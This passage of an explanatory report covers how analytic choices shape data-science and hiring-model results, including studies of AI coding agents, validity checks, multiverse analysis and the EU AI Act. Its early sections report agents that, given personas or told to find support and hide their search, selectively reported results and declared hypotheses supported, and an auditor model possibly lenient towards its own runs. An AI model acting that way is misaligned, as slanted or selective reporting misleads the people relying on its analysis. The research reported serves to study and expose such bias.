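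The differences that remained came from choices an analyst could defend. In the programming trial, strong confirmation-seeking agents deleted unusually long or short times much more often. In the football data, negative agents often adjusted for having many records of the same player, which tends to widen the margin of error, while strong confirmation-seeking agents used less cautious methods.

This is good evidence that agents follow instructions, but weak evidence about beliefs, because the agents at one end of the comparison were told to find support and conceal the search. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models, and it rejected a smaller share of that model's runs (18%) than of any other's. It may have been lenient towards work like its own, although two researchers checked a sample by hand and found no major disagreements.

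In a separate test, the researchers gave agents one human team's written method from the original football study and let them depart from it. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate. The agents still made different choices where the team's report gave no details, which suggests that a detailed request reduces the variation but does not eliminate it.

### Beliefs without orders

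In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a belief alone could change an agent's results. They gave each agent a description of a scientist with a strong opinion, then told it to analyse the data rigorously. They never asked for a particular finding. The questions were whether immigration affects support for welfare programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

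For each question, the researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run 20 agents with one persona and 20 with the opposing persona. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round with access to all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. An OpenAI model reviewed the 160 main findings and passed 137.

Opposing personas led to different findings on all four questions. On immigration, agents with the pro-immigration persona gave estimates that averaged 2.0 percentage points higher than those from agents with the anti-immigration persona. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams with opposing views at 2.8 points and say the agents reproduced 72% of it. But the human figure comes from the disputed experiment with 71 teams, so the resemblance doesn't establish that agents imitate a human prejudice. The evidence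 for the gap between the agents is stronger, because the researchers assigned the personas and kept everything else the same.

The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The personas still produced a gap of 0.8 points. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a related precaution for ordinary users: altering the data in reasonable ways to see whether the agent can still distinguish signal from noise.

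### Exploring and selecting

Agents with opposing personas got almost the same results in the first round, but the gap grew from round to round as they explored different specifications. The logs show how this could happen. Two agents found nearly identical small, negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The one with the anti-immigration persona recorded a consistent negative effect. The one with the pro-immigration persona wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimate, and planned to adjust for them, much like the analyst who investigated the students only because the first result surprised her. The adjustment was sensible, but it didn't reliably help the agent's side, since specifications that included it more often produced negative estimates.

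The gap widened again when the agents chose their main findings. On every question, the finding an agent reported was closer to its persona's belief than the average result from its last round.

The immigration results depended most on whether the agents measured immigration as a stock or a flow. The stock is the share of a country's residents who were born abroad, and the flow is the rate at which migrants arrive, usually after subtracting those who leave. A country can have many long-settled immigrants and few new ones. The agents were asked how "immigration" affects support for welfare, and the word could mean either.

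Miao and colleagues examined 4,392 specifications that had passed review, including some from agents with a neutral persona. They expressed the effect of each choice as an odds ratio, the factor by which the choice multiplies the odds of a positive estimate. After adjusting for other choices, the odds ratio was 0.11 for using stocks and 5.3 for using flows. If a specification would otherwise have had an even chance of a positive estimate, using stocks would cut that chance to about 10%, and using flows would raise it to about 84%. Compared with agents with the anti-immigration persona, those with the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks.

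A vague word therefore let the persona influence the result, but the researchers found a similar gap even when they removed the vagueness by telling every agent to estimate the effect of the stock on a combined welfare score. The agents could still choose the countries, years, adjustments and method.

A reader of the finished analysis would have struggled to detect any of this. The researchers gave summaries of 40 analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per analysis, without telling them that agents had done the work. For 31 of the analyses, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. But that is a loose standard, and agreement between reviewers was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

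### When a stated belief made no difference

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to newer versions of Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an added statement that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The statement had almost no effect on the average estimate. In a third set of runs, they told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

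| Runs that called the hypothesis supported | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The small increases in the second row could easily be chance, but the jump to 18 is unlikely to be. Claude Code's conclusions had changed even though its estimates barely had. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. With the instruction to select, only 8 plans had such a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one declared support. A manager who read only the summaries would have thought the evidence had become much stronger.

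Differences in design may explain why a belief affected the results of Miao and colleagues' agents but not those of Alizadeh and colleagues' agents. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing personas, told the agents to "recall your perspective" before each round, and measured the single result each agent selected. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, stated it once, and averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide any bias in which estimate an agent selected. The two studies also used different models. A belief that a user mentions in passing may affect results much less than one the prompt keeps repeating, but neither study tested this directly.

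Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so these experiments can show that a persona changed the answer, but not that the change made it less accurate. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 14 language models on simulated prices before and after hospital mergers, with a known effect built into the data. The models most likely to find the right answer under neutral wording were often the most easily swayed by hints about the desired result. A company that buys the most capable agent therefore can't assume that leading questions won't affect its answers.

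### Choices that a fixed list misses

To compare hundreds of analyses, researchers usually record the choices under preset headings, such as outcome, sample and method. These headings can miss a small choice that reverses the result. In the furniture chain's records, long commuters left less often than short commuters (25% against 30%) when students going to university counted as leavers. Suppose two agents use this definition and the same method, but one's code also deletes incomplete records. If the only incomplete records belong to the departing students, who gave no permanent address, this removes 5 people with long commutes and 25 with short ones. The rates become 23% (45 of 195) and 20% (35 of 175). Long commuters then look more likely to leave, although both agents' choices would be recorded identically under outcome and method.

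Bertran and colleagues sorted the choices in their agents' analyses into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted from 207 analyses of the football data didn't fit any of them. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, instead built their list from what they found in the code. Their software uses language models to separate the lines of each script that make an analytical decision from those that only do things like load a file. It then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. Finally, it gathers alternatives that a single analysis couldn't sensibly combine, such as treating skin tone as a continuous scale or splitting it into two categories. The researchers call each set a fork.

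They found 317 decision points in 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 analyses by human teams. Most were rare, but 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided them substantially. Bertran and colleagues' list had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analysts used most.

Some of the choices most strongly associated with an agent's verdict seem like minor technical details. The method of calculating the margin of error had the strongest association, but the ways agents handled players with no skin-tone rating and those rated in the middle were also linked to the verdict. These are only associations, because the agents chose their own combinations of methods. Changing one choice and rerunning the same code would be a better test of its effect.

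Reading the agents' reports is a poor substitute for reading their code. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code from the written reports, and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. The researchers' list of forks isn't definitive. When they repeated the final grouping on identical input, they got anywhere from roughly 281 to 317 forks, though the common forks were stable. All 40 that occurred in more than ten analyses reappeared when the researchers rebuilt the list from scratch.

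### Repeated runs as a map

Human researchers rarely record every model they try and discard. An agent can log all of them, and Miao and colleagues used these logs to judge how unusual a reported result is. They define an "m-value" for a result t as

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of logged results ≤ t) and (share of logged results ≥ t).

If 20 of 1,000 logged results are at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. An m-value concerns how the result might change if the same data were analysed differently, whereas a p-value concerns new data analysed the same way. For the immigration question, the central 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. An ordinary report would show the chain's manager only the narrower interval. The whole map cost about $100 to produce.

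When the researchers placed 897 human results on this map, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if people's analyses resembled random draws from the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider the excess a sign of selective reporting. That is possible, but people may also use good methods that agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that didn't appear in the agents' logs.

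Agents also have their own modelling habits. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's main analysis typically included stocks and flows together, which none of the 342 human models in their sample did. A result at the edge of the range agents produce could therefore come from the one analyst who chose the right method. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that mapping many analyses is a useful way to acknowledge uncertainty but a bad way to avoid hard decisions about theory.

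The map also depends on someone keeping the logs. Baker and colleagues warn that agents improvising on a researcher's own computer leave no verifiable record. Without one, a user can run an agent 50 times for $84, at $1.68 a run, and publish the run she likes best.

### From testing hypotheses to judging people

A persona is an instruction, and developers train language models to follow instructions. An agent that acts on a persona is more like an employee whose manager has said what to find than a developer with a prejudice she has never noticed or written down. Because the researchers deliberately wrote explicit personas, the experiments don't show that agents have their own prejudices about groups of people, or that a user's unspoken belief would influence an agent. Such a belief could still influence an agent through phrasing such as "Show me that".

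The tasks also differed from building a model that ranks applicants or selects people for investigation, since most were to determine whether one thing was related to another. Testing a predictive model on new cases might expose an agent that had improved its results by deleting awkward records, but it wouldn't expose a badly chosen target. Suppose the furniture chain's manager asks for a model that finds "reliable employees" and remarks that people with long commutes are never reliable. The agent might then use punctuality as the target instead of length of service, and the model could pass its tests without anyone noticing that the remark had influenced the choice.

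The chain could investigate this more easily with agents than with people, because a human team can't forget what its manager said and start again. It could give the request to 20 agents with the remark and 20 without, then compare the targets they chose. But if all 40 agents chose punctuality because it was the easiest thing to find in the records, the chain would find no effect from the remark. It would still have to decide whether punctuality was what it meant by "reliable".

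## Procedures for exposing and testing these choices

The chain's manager could define "reliable" before any person or agent opens the personnel records. Researchers have proposed many procedures for exposing and testing such choices, from the first proposal to the last check on a finished model. Most are easy to describe, but there is little evidence that they improve models.

### Deciding whether to build a model

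A bad project is easiest to abandon before it starts. Once a team has spent months on a model, it may be reluctant to consider anything else. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud-detection system for over two years before realising that more than 90% of its flags were false.

Their guidebook is a set of 132 questions for public agencies to discuss before committing to a model. The researchers developed it over eight months with 32 people from four American agencies and three community advocacy groups. The questions cover the model's goals (52), its social and legal setting (38), data and methods (18), and who will maintain and oversee it (24).

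The agency appoints a facilitator, who picks a topic and invites the people it concerns. They discuss a shortlist of questions, and the facilitator notes any disagreements and anything nobody can answer. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the work still to do and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and invites anonymous comments online.

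The furniture chain isn't a public agency, but it could ask many of the same questions, including whether the organisation and the people affected have the same goals. If the chain asked its staff, it might learn that people quit because managers change their shifts at short notice. It could then make shifts more predictable instead of rejecting applicants who seem likely to leave. Testing the retention model would not have revealed this problem, because a model can predict departures accurately without anyone knowing what causes them.

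Early discussion is less useful for problems that appear only in the data. CarCorp's team, for example, learned late that many credit scores fell in a range straddling its threshold of 500. Several people who worked on the guidebook therefore wanted to return to the questions throughout a project. Kawakami and colleagues also suggest that only AI practitioners may need to take part in the discussion of data and methods, which seems a mistake. That discussion includes whether the meaning of a record has changed over time, and a child-welfare worker is more likely than a developer to know whether "reunification" has always meant returning a child to a parent.

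The researchers gathered evidence about what agencies need, not about how well the guidebook works. Participants said they had no structured opportunity to discuss such matters early on. One said that leaders had asked for a model to help choose fraud investigations. The team tried to dissuade them because the model would produce many false positives and the investigations were intrusive. Developers can evidently recognise a bad project, but it is unclear whether a formal discussion would change their leaders' minds. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, which Kawakami and colleagues' website labels version 1 and a work in progress.

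### The case against predicting

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that developers should have to justify a whole class of models before anyone uses them. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. At present, critics usually have to show that such a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would presume it illegitimate until its developers had answered seven objections:

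- A correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision.
- The target may not match the construct.
- The training data may not resemble the people the model will judge.
- Some outcomes in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- The model may work worse for some groups, and technical fixes can't fully solve this.
- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the money the model was meant to save.
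- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The last objection helped to stop an American plan for allocating donated kidneys, which would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of receiving a donated kidney, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. The fourth objection is harder to judge in advance. According to Wang and colleagues, the health technology company Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted, but a later study measured 0.63.

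The researchers examined eight consequential systems, including COMPAS and Optum's care-management algorithm, and found some evidence for every objection in every system, but they class the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection. They plausibly attribute this to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. They chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random. Their findings are a good reason to question any new system of this kind, but they don't show that it will fail.

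A system needs more justification when the stakes are higher. Wang and colleagues would ask little of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. They would ask much more of a court, because a defendant can't choose another court and may go to jail. The furniture chain falls somewhere in between. Its applicants can look for work elsewhere, unless the other employers nearby use the same model.

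*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to consider whether a model could hurt people even if it succeeds. Its example is a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions can do serious harm, but so can correct ones, which can expose someone to violence at home or to prosecution.

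### Lotteries, simple rules and human judgement

An organisation that decides against a model still needs a way to choose people. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, such as those that gave health workers and older people early access to Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. People could understand these rules, argue about them and predict roughly when their turn would come. Another option is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

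Comparing a model with a lottery also shows how much the model adds. Suppose 200 applicants meet the chain's minimum standard for 50 jobs, and half of them would stay for a year. A lottery would hire about 25 people who stay. If the model hired 28, the chain would have to decide whether three more people staying was worth the cost of the model and the risk of systematically turning away one group.

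The usual reply to critics of such models is that people decide badly too, since they get tired, are inconsistent and have their own prejudices. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this reply the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic about machines when the decisions are about people.

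The reply is sound as a demand for equal scrutiny. If the chain's recruiters picked only 22 people who stayed, they would be doing worse than the lottery, and choosing them over the model would be a poor decision. The managers Cowgill and his co-authors studied made a similar mistake when they abandoned AI for human review that produced larger disparities. But even with equal error rates, the two methods aren't equivalent, because an applicant whom one recruiter wrongly rejects may impress another at the next shop, whereas a single model would make the same mistake at every shop.

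### Validity checks for "good employee"

Suppose the chain decides to build a model, and the sales team again proposes first-year sales as its target. The earlier checks on medical spending were a shortened version of a list by Jacobs and Wallach, which begins with reliability. A reliable measure gives similar results each time if what it measures hasn't changed. To test this, the chain could rank its staff twice, once by sales in odd weeks and once by sales in even weeks. If the two rankings have little in common, sales depend heavily on luck. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a measure of teaching based on pupils' test results, though he is unlikely to have improved that much.

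The team then checks face validity, or whether the results look plausible, by showing shop managers the names at the top and bottom of the list. This takes an afternoon and can expose gross errors, such as comparing a part-timer with full-time staff. But managers may also object to a ranking because it contradicts their prejudices, so their reaction alone is weak evidence.

Content validity takes more thought, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts. The team first has to say what it means by "good", since people disagree about it. It then lists what belongs to that meaning and compares the list with what the tills record. If "good" includes helping colleagues, sales figures miss part of it. Finally, the team checks whether the score combines the parts sensibly. Adding sales to punctuality implies that high enough sales can make up for always being late, which the chain may not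 believe.

The next two checks require other data. For convergent validity, the team compares sales with another measure of good work, such as customers' ratings. The two should broadly agree, and the team should look into cases where an employee does well on only one. For discriminant validity, the team looks for signs that sales reflect something other than good work, such as how busy a shop is. Suppose one employee serves 1,000 customers who spend an average of £50, and another, in a quieter shop, serves 600 who spend an average of £70. The first sells £50,000 and the second £42,000, although the second sells more to each customer. If the chain tends to send one group of employees to quieter shops, a model trained on total sales will underrate that group.

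Predictive validity concerns whether sales predict other things that a good employee should produce, such as customers who come back. It is easy to confuse with the ordinary test of a model, which shows whether the model can predict sales. Jacobs and Wallach admit that hypothesis validity is not clearly distinct from predictive validity. To test it, the chain could send a random half of its new staff on a training course that it has good evidence improves people's work. If they sell no more than the others, sales may be a poor measure of what the course improves.

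The last check concerns the consequences of using the measure. If staff learn that the chain hires and promotes based on sales, they may stop helping colleagues and compete for the customers who look richest. Relying on sales would then make them a worse measure of good work.

A system can't pass or fail these checks overall, because validity is a matter of degree. The chain also can't use them to decide whether "good" should mean selling a lot or staying a long time. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as questions of value instead of hiding them in mathematics.

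The evidence for these validity checks comes from applying them to systems whose faults were already known, including COMPAS and the care-management algorithm. Faults are easier to find with hindsight, so this doesn't show how often a team would catch them in advance. The experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing prevention, since people who saw relevance scores alongside performance scores chose more relevant targets. But the researchers supplied those scores, whereas a team doing validity checks has to produce its own evidence.

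### Comparing two targets in a simulator

A manager who finds these checks abstract might learn more from seeing who would get the job. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a free online simulator for this purpose. It uses real people's results on 11 cognitive tests, grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The user defines a good employee by setting five sliders for how much each trait matters, then sets them again for a second definition.

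The sliders matter because changing the weights can change which applicant wins. For example, one applicant might score 80 for memory and 40 for restraint, while another scores 50 and 75. If memory counts for 70% and restraint for 30%, the first applicant wins 68 to 57.5. If the weights are reversed, the second wins 67.5 to 52.

The simulator calculates a weighted score for everyone in the data, then labels 100 people drawn at random from the top 15% as "good" and everyone else as not good. It trains one model for each of the user's definitions and shows the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects, along with error rates for each group. Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often lead to major differences in who is selected.

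The random draw could make two models differ even if their definitions were the same. A user could start by giving both definitions identical settings to see how much the results vary from the draw alone. Because the data contain no record of how anyone performed at work, the simulator can show that a definition favours one group, but not that it identifies better employees.

Gala and colleagues left user studies to future work, so their paper doesn't show whether the simulator changes anyone's decisions. They do explain how an organisation could adapt the code to its own data. The furniture chain could then compare sales with length of service, or one manager's judgments of which employees are good with another's. This would be more useful than the sliders, because the chain would be comparing targets it might actually use.

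### Datasheets and checklists

The quality of a target depends on the records behind it, and developers often work with records that somebody else collected. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposes that the people who create a dataset write a datasheet for those who will use it. The datasheet covers why they collected the data, what the data contain, how they gathered, cleaned and labelled them, and which uses are suitable. A datasheet for the sales team's data would state that the team had removed everyone who left within a year. Without it, a colleague might use the file to study why people quit, unaware that it leaves out those who quit early.

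Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked machine learning engineers to think aloud as they examined unfamiliar training data for facial recognition, and gave some of them a datasheet. The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. They also used it extensively to work out the details of a problem once they had noticed it.

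This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns whether people notice and understand a problem, not whether they fix it. A reminder about bias did little to reduce it in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment. Boyd's engineers also received a completed datasheet, whereas in an ordinary company someone has to find the time to write one.

The people who would write datasheets may see little point in them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes a study in which 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from datasheets. The study found that documentation at the company was ad hoc and that the practitioners didn't connect the questions with responsible AI. The people who document the data already know it, so their work mostly benefits others.

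*From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of documentation tools, criticises a tendency to put off integrating the tools into everyday work. It recommends institutional solutions over ones that depend on individuals. At the furniture chain, for instance, the personnel department could refuse to release data for a new model until the existing datasheet was complete. Such a rule would get the form filled in, but not necessarily carefully.

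Smith and colleagues' playbook includes a checklist for catching omissions in problem formulation. Teams using it are meant to name the person responsible for ethical questions, describe uses for which the model is unsuitable, and consider whether automation has made similar problems worse before. The most relevant item for a vague question is to list the nuances that may be lost when a goal becomes a machine learning task. For "good employee", the sales team might list help given to colleagues, honesty with customers, and the difference between busy and quiet shops.

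The list can reveal only the problems that the team can imagine. Developers who sincerely believe that only selling matters will think nothing has been lost and tick the box. The playbook's questions are sensible because they draw on more than 100 earlier sources and the advice of 18 experts, but this doesn't show whether people who use the playbook choose better targets.

### Stating choices in advance

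A datasheet can describe a choice fully without revealing that the team made it after seeing the results. To prevent this, researchers in psychology and medicine often register a dated plan before they analyse their data. Before comparing long and short commutes, the chain's analysts could likewise register whether they will count students leaving for university as having quit, which records they will exclude and which comparison they will base their conclusion on. An analyst who later switched definitions because the first result surprised her would then have to say so.

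The plan for a predictive model should also name the groups the team will compare, the error rates it will use and the result that would make it abandon the model. Otherwise, a team that finds a large gap in false positive rates can report the false discovery rate instead.

Registering a plan doesn't stop people from adding other analyses, but it lets readers tell which ones were planned. Readers can then give less weight to a late addition, such as the comparison Ferman and Finamor thought of after their planned one proved inconclusive.

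A rule for judging results offers little protection if the analyst can still choose which results to judge. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select supporting results, at least six of the eight runs with such a rule still ended in a verdict of support. The plan has to specify the data and methods as well as the rule.

A detailed plan can also commit a team to a bad idea, which is why Guerdan and colleagues oppose fixing the target in advance. As a reasonable compromise, the team can explore one part of the records freely, write its plan, and then test the model on records that nobody has examined. The team can still change the plan as long as it documents when and why.

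### Running the alternatives

If several choices are defensible, a team can run the analysis with every combination of them. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis and each combination a "universe". The results show whether a conclusion holds under most combinations or depends on one or two decisions.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness. Their models predicted which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, using census survey data. The researchers varied nine decisions, such as whether to leave out race or sex, how to group ages and incomes, which algorithm to use and where to set the cut-off. Each decision had between two and five options, so the number of combinations was

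4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440.

Each model's score measured how far it departed from equalised odds. The score was the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate (the share of people with public insurance whom the model identified) or the false positive rate. A score of 0 means that the groups have identical rates, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so many models performed about equally well but had very different fairness scores. The most influential decision was whether to balance the training and test data by insurance status, race, both or neither, which many developers would consider routine. This choice alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%.

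The researchers then tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. They compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities, included or left out certain groups, and used all the test data or only a part, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model scored 0.638 in the original test and 0, the fairest possible score, in another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking".

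Combining groups can hide a large gap, as the following invented figures show.

| Group | People with public insurance | Identified by the model | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Minority A | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Minority B | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Both minorities combined | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A developer finds no gap in this rate when comparing White people with everyone else, but finds a gap of 50 percentage points (0.5 on the researchers' scale) when comparing all three groups.

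The extreme scores in the study could come from very small groups, even if the models treated large groups similarly. The smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data. If a test includes just two insured people from such a group, the model can identify both, one or neither, so the group's true positive rate can only be 100%, 50% or 0%. Since the fairness score depends on the largest gap, one or two people can push it close to 1. This may also help explain why the choice of data split mattered so much. Developers should report the size of each group and a margin of error along with any fairness score.

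Not all 61,440 specifications were defensible. The researchers included the practice of dropping small racial groups because developers do it, but they strongly advise against it. They also warn against just picking the model with the best scores, because with so many models to choose from, those scores may be due to luck.

A team can run a random sample of the combinations instead of all of them. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of 1% of their results, about 614 models each, their estimates of each decision's importance had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The samples were much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

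A multiverse analysis can still leave out the choice that matters most. Every model in this study had the same target, so the results don't show the effect of choosing another. The furniture chain should include sales, length of service and other plausible meanings of "good" in its own analysis. It should also expect its list of choices to be incomplete, as Bertran and colleagues' list was.

### Being consulted and being able to say no

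People outside the team may notice choices that its members overlook. Subject experts often know how the records came about, as the doctors did when they explained why pneumonia patients with asthma seemed to be at low risk. People the model will be used to assess know how a mistake would harm them. In Rotterdam, welfare recipients could have told developers how easy it was to break a reporting rule by accident. Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the project, although they may depend on the organisation for access to data.

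Public involvement can't contribute much if it comes too late. A community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies tend to postpone involving the public until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". By then, a team can adjust a cut-off or rewrite an explanation, but it is unlikely to change what the tool predicts.

Involving people early doesn't give them any power either. Suppose the furniture chain shows its plans to a panel of shop workers, who object that sales depend on which shop a person works in. If the panel is only advisory, the manager can thank them and carry on. If the chain's rules forbid using the model without the panel's approval, the manager has to change the target, persuade the panel or abandon the model. Amsterdam's Participation Council had only an advisory role on the city's welfare model.

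Organisations can avoid misunderstandings by agreeing the terms of a discussion beforehand. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for public deliberation about AI, recommends starting with a document that sets out the discussion's scope, timetable, authority and limits. It also calls for agreed definitions and a log of arguments and counter-arguments. The log would show whether anyone had answered the shop workers' objection, though it wouldn't oblige the manager to accept the objection.

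Kawakami and colleagues at first planned to require everyone at a workshop to agree on the final recommendation, which would have given each person a veto. Participants thought this impractical, so the report template has a place for unresolved objections instead. Even when the agency acts in good faith, it only consults the public, because people comment after it has published the report and it decides how to respond.

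Developers may lack the power to stop a project, as did the team that tried to dissuade its leaders from building a fraud model. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) recommends that ethics toolkits treat ethics work as a problem for collective action and help practitioners argue for the time and resources to do it, which a checklist that a junior developer completes alone does not do.

A panel with a veto can block a good model and leave a worse practice in place, and a well-organised group can use the veto to protect its own interests. Existing shop workers, for example, might prefer a definition of "good employee" that favours applicants like themselves. The chain could limit these risks by including unsuccessful applicants on the panel, giving the panel the recruiters' error rates as well as the model's, and requiring it to publish its reasons for rejecting a model.

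## What standards and laws require

An organisation can skip any of these procedures unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Most rules about bias cover the quality of the data or the results of the finished model. Few cover the choice of target. The clearest legal duty that does is in the European Union's AI Act, and it won't apply until December 2027.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

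The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The furniture chain would be the provider of a hiring model it built for itself.

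Article 10 is the Act's rule on training and test data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. The examples in the table are invented.

| Point | What the practices must cover | Example from the furniture chain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Using first-year sales as the target |
| (b) | Where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them | The tills record sales for the accounts, not to judge staff |
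| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Removing everyone who left within a year |
| (d) | Assumptions, especially about what the data measure | Sales show how good an employee is |
| (e) | Whether enough suitable data are available | Few records from small shops |
| (f) | Biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Managers send one group to quieter shops |
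| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Comparing sales per customer |
| (h) | Gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them | No record of help given to colleagues |

Point (d), on assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", comes closest to a check of construct validity. But it doesn't explicitly require evidence, so the chain might comply just by writing that it assumes sales reflect the quality of an employee. Point (a) is less clear, but "design choices" seems to include the choice of target. A provider could argue that it doesn't, because the point belongs to a paragraph about datasets, but that argument seems weak because the target is itself a column in the training data.

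Point (f) requires an examination as well as a statement, but only for biases with the listed effects. A target that was equally inaccurate for every group could fall outside it. The point emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when the benefits office used its own skewed records to decide whom to investigate next.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The 52 people under 27 in Rotterdam's data would probably have been too few to count as representative. Relevance matters most when choosing the target. Providers must also consider where and in what setting people will use the system, so the chain couldn't simply train a model on city shops and use it in villages.

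These requirements are weaker for systems that don't learn from data. For those, Article 10 covers only the test data.

Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document their main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is designed to optimise. The chain would therefore have to document its choice of sales. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider then assesses its own compliance.

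### New dates and sensitive data

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and did not change the eight points.

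Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the chain introduced its hiring model in November 2027 and never redesigned it, Article 10 would never apply to it. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. As an exception, the original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The permission already applies, so providers can use this data to look for bias before the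 duties begin.

The conditions remain strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Read literally, the ban on sharing could exclude an independent auditor. Deletion could also make it harder to check later whether the correction has lasted.

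The extension does not require anyone to look for bias, so an agency in DUO's position, with no data on its students' origins, could still choose not to investigate. If it did investigate, it might have to rely on figures from the national statistics office, as DUO's auditors did, because the permission covers sensitive personal data only when other data would not be enough.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

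In the United States, NIST's Special Publication 1270, in which Schwartz and colleagues sorted bias by origin, gives detailed advice on decisions made before training, but the advice is not legally binding.

They criticise teams that find available data first and then adapt the question to fit it. They think developers should be able to show that a system measures the concept it is meant to. They also treat variable names such as "criminality" and "hireability" as possible signs of a badly designed project.

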